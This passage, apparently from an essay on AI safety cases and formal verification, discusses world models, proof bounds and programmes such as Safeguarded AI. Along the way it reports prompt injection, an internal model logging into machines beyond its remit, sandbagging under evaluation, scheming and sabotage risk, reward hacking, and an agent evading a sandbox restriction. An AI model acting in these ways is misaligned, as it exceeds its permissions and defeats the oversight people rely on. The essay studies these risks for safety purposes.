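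These figures describe the model without its other safeguards, and OpenAI's later models are better at resisting such attacks. But better resistance mainly means that an attacker has to try more often. It is safer to assume that some page will eventually fool the model and to limit what can happen next. OpenAI restricted network access from the agent's command line and switched off its memory of earlier conversations at launch. An engineer could try to prove that such restrictions hold whatever the model does.

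Tool failures usually aren't deliberate, but there are few enough kinds that the engineer can require the agent to stay safe under all of them. A tool may return an error, an outdated answer or nothing at all. A tool that never works makes it impossible for the agent to finish its task, so any claim about finishing has to be probabilistic.

An ordinary fault can still cause trouble if the agent responds to it badly. In July 2026, OpenAI described an incident involving one of its internal models. After finding that a computing resource had disappeared, the model logged in to other machines belonging to the same person and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI rated the incident low severity. A statistical model of how often resources disappear would not have predicted the AI's response.

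Numerical noise can change which word a language model outputs. Bounding the rounding error, as engineers do for small controllers, is rarely practical for a large language model, but it is unnecessary if the proof covers every output the model could produce. For example, a restriction that blocks all payments works whether or not a rounding error caused the model to attempt one. Without such a proof, engineers have to rely on repeated tests with the software and hardware that will be used.

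**The model's own decisions** are the hardest case, because training may have given the model aims its developers didn't intend. The evidence so far suggests severe harm from these decisions is unlikely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in February 2026, but raised its rating to "low" in its August report, according to The Next Web.

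Test results may be a poor guide here, because a model with hidden aims could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Behaviour can also depend heavily on instructions. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others in some tests when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly.

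Shah and colleagues recommend training the model to have the right aims and also treating it as an "untrusted insider", with monitoring and limited access in case the training fails. Assuming that an attacker has limited access is better supported for a model than for a human, because the developer decides which files and tools the model can reach. Assumptions about limited skill are less well supported, since a model with hidden aims might deliberately underperform when developers measure its abilities. A worst-case proof should therefore rely on limits to the model's access rather than on its apparent abilities.

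A safety case doesn't have to treat every typing error by the model as sabotage. For mistakes that are easy to undo, it can rely on the measured error rate. Constant suspicion also has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards against misaligned behaviour in Astra may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

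### When the choices interact

Treating the six choices separately can hide dangerous combinations. Suppose a malicious web page tricks the agent into preparing a harmful email, and the agent asks its user to confirm it. The part of the safety case about web pages relies on the user to spot the problem. The part about users uses an estimate from ordinary tasks that people catch 90% of mistakes. That estimate doesn't apply here, because nobody designed those mistakes to look innocent, and the attacker can word the email so that the user is likely to approve it. The engineer has to let the attacker choose the email first and then measure how often users catch emails written to deceive them.

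## Whether a worst-case model of an AI system's world can be built

A deceptive email makes a manageable worst case because the attacker can only choose the text. An agent that can act anywhere on the internet faces far more possibilities, as does a robot that shares a building with people. Before anyone can prove that such a system is safe in the worst case, they have to write down what the world around it might do.

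### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues made this task central to a research programme they call guaranteed safe AI. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure.

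Some specifications hardly need a world model. An engineer can check "the software never sends a payment" by looking at the software alone, because the specification is about outputs. Checking "nobody comes to harm" requires a world model that connects each output to its consequences. Under the definition, the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should include too much rather than too little.

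The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the corridor robot.

| Level | World model | For the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | The robot has learned from recordings of people walking |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts what the camera will show next |
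| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written | The generator must take published theories of walking seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Specialists have checked every assumption about pedestrians |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The braking equations follow from physics |
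| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | The software never orders a speed above its limit |

Levels 0 and 5 both omit a world model, but for opposite reasons. A level 5 claim must hold whatever the surroundings do, so it can only be about things the surroundings cannot affect. This excludes claims such as "the robot never hurts anyone". Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its engineered parts and weaker models of its interactions with society.

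People are the hardest part to model. The paper questions whether a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and says such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. It suggests a nondeterministic world model instead, which would give each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier would have to check the specification against every combination of these behaviours. This is demonic resolution, as in the corridor theorem. The model doesn't need to predict what a person will do, but the set must include whatever they do.

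### When the world model is wrong

Sooner or later a person will do something outside the set. Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this in a footnote. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of them. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A robot whose controller runs every 0.05 seconds takes 72,000 steps an hour. The formula then gives these guarantees:

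| Chance of a model error per step | One hour | One eight-hour shift | A year of 250 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 93.1% | 56.2% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.93% | 99.4% | 23.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 98.6% |

These are lower bounds, since a model error need not lead to harm. Somebody may exceed V while walking away from the robot.

The formula holds if the steps are independent, but it only requires that the probability of an error at each step be at most ε given that the model has been right so far. Multiplying the probabilities of no error over n steps then gives the bound. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, the errors could each fall on a different day, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε. For one shift at one error in a million steps, that lowers the guarantee from 56% to 42%.

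It is harder to ensure that ε describes the steps the system will take. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, because the model's training data did not include the forklifts there. The model may be right almost everywhere and still be wrong about the route the robot now takes. A planner that searches a faulty model for good routes will tend to pick routes that look good because of the model's errors. An error rate measured on ordinary journeys is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on the journeys such a planner picks, much as an average failure rate is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success.

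Small values of ε also take a lot of evidence to establish. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below ε, an engineer needs roughly 3/ε independent steps without an error. For one in 100 million, that is about 4,200 hours of driving, which a small fleet could manage. For one in 10 billion, it is about 417,000 hours, and the hospital will have changed before the robots complete them.

The engineer can also lower ε by adding more behaviours to the model. If V rises from 1 metre per second to 12.4, roughly the top speed of a world-class sprinter, the model covers practically everyone. But the gap the corridor robot needs before it may accelerate then grows from 1.70 metres to about 14.2, so the robot would hardly ever move in a busy hospital.

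An engineer who wants a worst-case proof has to list what the AI system's surroundings might do, keep the list short enough that something useful can be proved, and find the proof. People who argue about guaranteed safety often treat these as a single task, although progress on one may not help with the others.

### Listing what might happen

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that formal verification had its classic successes on systems such as device drivers, whose interface with the outside world is well defined. An engineer only needs to know what can come through such an interface, not what is on the other side. A self-driving car in rush-hour traffic has no comparable boundary. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible to define all the variables that matter, let alone the values they could take. For example, a model that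 allows every possible speed for the van ahead could still be missing a variable for the mattress on its roof.

(Seshia later became one of the authors of the guaranteed safe AI paper, so this isn't an objection that its authors had overlooked.)

Software has the same difficulty when its specification covers other people's computers. Proving that a program never crashes requires a model of the program, but proving that it never damages any other machine on the internet would require a model of all those machines, including their undiscovered bugs.

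Biology is even harder to model. The proposal critics attack most often is Tegmark and Omohundro's idea that DNA synthesisers should check a safety proof before acting. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The models such a proof would need don't exist. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes, and a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. Even a perfect model of physics would need the body's initial state, which nobody can measure in enough detail.

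Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic presumably depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics alone. They would infer those facts from observations and allow generously for uncertainty.

Defenders also reply that a proof needs bounds, not a simulation. An engineer can show that a bridge will hold without tracking every atom in the steel. They are right, but the engineer's proof depends on known, useful bounds on the strength of steel. Nobody knows a comparable bound on what an unfamiliar virus could do to a person. The only safe assumption would be that the virus might kill them, and a machine that relied on that assumption would not make anything new.

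Another reply is to prove something narrower, for example that the machine cannot produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This seems achievable, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. The theorem would be valuable, but it wouldn't cover pathogens missing from the list.

### Keeping the list short enough

Seshia and colleagues warn that even if the engineers know all the variables, a model that includes too much is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. The sprinter in the corridor causes this problem.

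Seshia and colleagues propose that the design tool search for a set of assumptions under which the system is guaranteed to meet its specification, and which the system can check while it runs, instead of describing the whole environment. A car that must keep its distance might monitor how many vehicles are nearby, how fast they are going and how their drivers behave. If an assumption fails, the car can detect that its guarantee no longer holds and, ideally, explain why to a human. The weakest sufficient assumptions would be best, but a stronger set may be easier to monitor. According to Seshia and colleagues, early work had shown that tools can extract such assumptions in simple cases.

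Monitoring makes a short list much less dangerous, because the system no longer has to assume the list is complete. But a monitor can only check what the sensors measure, so it may miss the mattress. It also has to raise the alarm early enough. By the time a car detects that the driver ahead is braking harder than the model allows, it may already be too close to stop. The engineer therefore needs a second proof that the car can reach a safe state from wherever it is when the alarm sounds, and that proof needs its own environment model.

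### Has the problem only moved?

In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general complaint about using world models, saying of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. Hatfield-Dodds recommends a portfolio of methods and objects to claims that one of them is sufficient, but doesn't oppose formal verification as such.

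Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three answers of very uneven quality.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ does this, provided that someone can justify the value of ε.

They also argue that an AI could only seize control by reliably carrying out complicated plans, and that if AI becomes capable enough for that, it must be possible to build accurate world models. I don't think this follows. A dangerous AI could succeed with an accurate model of one route to its goal, but the verifier's model has to cover every route.

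The best answer from defenders of world models is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Threat modelling also relies on such beliefs, which it lists as assumptions in ordinary language. Writing the list formally helps because the verifier will reveal any unstated assumption that the proof needs, though it cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought of. The engineer still has to do the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends to decide what goes into the model, so the two methods are less opposed than the argument suggests.

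Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a model with billions of parameters is far too large to verify. This is true with existing tools, which struggle to give whole-journey guarantees even for networks with a few hundred nodes. But the framework doesn't require verifying or explaining the network itself, because a verifier can instead check each output of the AI system, or a simpler program that the AI has written.

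### Cheaper proofs

Finding the proof used to be a serious obstacle in itself. Kabra and colleagues built a system that used GPT-5 to prove five hard hybrid games. They tried each game with two batches of four parallel runs, and stopped a batch when one run succeeded or the batch had spent $12 on the language model. Nine of the ten batches found a proof, each costing between $2 and $7 and taking 17 to 47 minutes. The nuclear coolant problem, which had taken a human expert three days, cost $6.90 in one batch and $5.80 in the other.

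GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these prices are probably too high. Five problems are a small sample, but the designers picked them to be difficult.

For a harder task, Kabra and colleagues then removed some of the starting assumptions from each game, described in ordinary language the kind of strategy they wanted, and had the system work out the strategy and the missing conditions. The language model guessed the condition at each difficult point of the game, and a solver or theorem prover checked the guess. If a guess failed, the language model could attempt a more elaborate proof or revise an earlier guess.

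This succeeded for four of the five games within a budget of 10 dollars per game. In the forest game, the system found that the department's strategy of topping up both species to their balance levels works only if neither population starts above its balance level and neither balance level is below the required minimum.

AI already helps with more than the proof. An engineer who doesn't know which assumptions would make a design provable can have a machine look for them. When proofs take little effort, it also becomes practical to test many versions of an environment model, for example by raising V step by step until the proof fails. This makes it much easier to find the broadest list under which something useful is still provable.

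However, people chose the games' equations for the two species, decided which choices belonged to the department and which to the opponent, and limited what each could do. The opponent in the forest game can make the department wait for funding, but it cannot cause a disease outbreak, a hard winter or poaching. The theorem is correct without these events, and a theorem prover will not detect that they are missing.

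The system can also prove something other than what the user wanted. When Kabra and colleagues left out an early planning step, the system produced verified solutions for three games, but one wasn't the kind of solution the user had described.

### Can AI write the list?

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will also help build the world model. People have written such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but they accept that this may not work for systems that deal with the economy, ecosystems or human users. One alternative is to have language models write the world model as a program that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues say the main difficulty would probably be making its predictions accurate.

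Delgrange proposes a full cycle of this kind, which starts when an agent enters unfamiliar surroundings. A language model writes a program that describes how the surroundings seem to work. A verifier checks the program against the agent's specification and reports counterexamples, and the language model revises the program. The agent then acts on the result, gathers new observations and starts again. For instance, if something blocked a warehouse corridor, the agent would rewrite its model and plan a way round. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

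It also suggests training the language model by rewarding it when the verifier accepts its programs. But the language model could easily earn this reward by leaving out dangers, since a model of the warehouse without forklifts is easier to verify than one with them. New observations would correct this mistake only after the robot had encountered a forklift. So the reward would also have to depend on how well the program covers events that the language model hasn't seen.

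AI could certainly make lists longer. A language model can read thousands of accident reports and suggest hazards that a small engineering team would miss. But engineers would still lack a way to tell when the list is complete. If an AI adds fifty hazards, the list might be nearly complete or still missing many more. The test for level 2 world models has the same limit. It checks whether a learned model gives enough weight to theories that people have already written down, so it cannot detect a theory that nobody has thought of. Engineers could roughly estimate how complete a list is by withholding reports of past accidents and seeing how many of them the AI anticipates, but that would measure how well it finds the kinds of accident that have already happened.

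### What current safety cases describe

Published assessments of the field agree that the assumptions are a weak point. *Science of Safe AI* says that worst-case guarantees are generally hard to obtain because the tools don't scale and the proofs need assumptions about the environment. The workshop participants considered probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, though these can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs.

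*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on an international meeting, describes formal verification as providing a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It concludes that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems would behave. Proofs have since become easier to find, but that doesn't make the assumptions easier to specify.

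Existing safety cases for such systems don't attempt a formal world model, and at least one contains little description of the environment even in words. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it and could not tell whether "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

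The safety case describes the environment as "internal deployment". The reviewers found no full account of which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. They couldn't tell whether the model might be available across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail.

These omissions affect the argument itself. DeepMind reasons that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as a top human to do so. The reviewers respond with two accidents. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident required stealth, only one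 bad change sent through a channel where it could do great damage. Whether Gemini has access to such a channel depends on where it is deployed, which the safety case leaves vague.

The reviewers also praise DeepMind's document for being more explicit than most public safety arguments. They had only limited contact with the company, so a fuller description may exist internally. They were also unsure whether the safety case played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

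A clear description of an AI system's environment can still leave out things the system can affect. Suppose a developer tests an agent on a machine with a live internet connection, and the agent gets around a restriction and starts to act on real websites. An environment model that contained only the test and its intended tools would omit those websites, however thoroughly it covered the test. The developer could try to add the rest of the internet to the model, but disconnecting the machine would be much easier and would make the smaller model more accurate.

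### Safeguarded AI narrows its target

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas that the British government has paid for, has moved in a similar direction. Dalrymple originally directed the £59 million programme, which is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" that lets through only what comes with a mathematical guarantee. The organisers hoped that this would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

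In November 2025 the programme dropped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose and moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has made cybersecurity the programme's first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

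The new thesis supports the distinction between finding proofs and choosing assumptions. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore aims to help people audit both, by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions and by checking at run time whether observations still fit the model. The thesis doesn't report how well these tools perform.

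Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can sometimes list everything an attacker could do. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An attacker on the network can only send data, so the model can allow for any data, and useful properties may still be provable. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

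According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, teams can now apply for money to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system. If the red team breaks in although the proof is correct, it will have found something missing from the model or the specification. For example, the chip might leak a secret key through its power consumption, which a model of incoming data would not include. The builders can then add what was missing and try again, with little harm to anyone. Engineers building a hospital robot could not let people get hurt to learn what their model had left out, so they would need to find the gaps through simulations, near misses and trials at walking pace.
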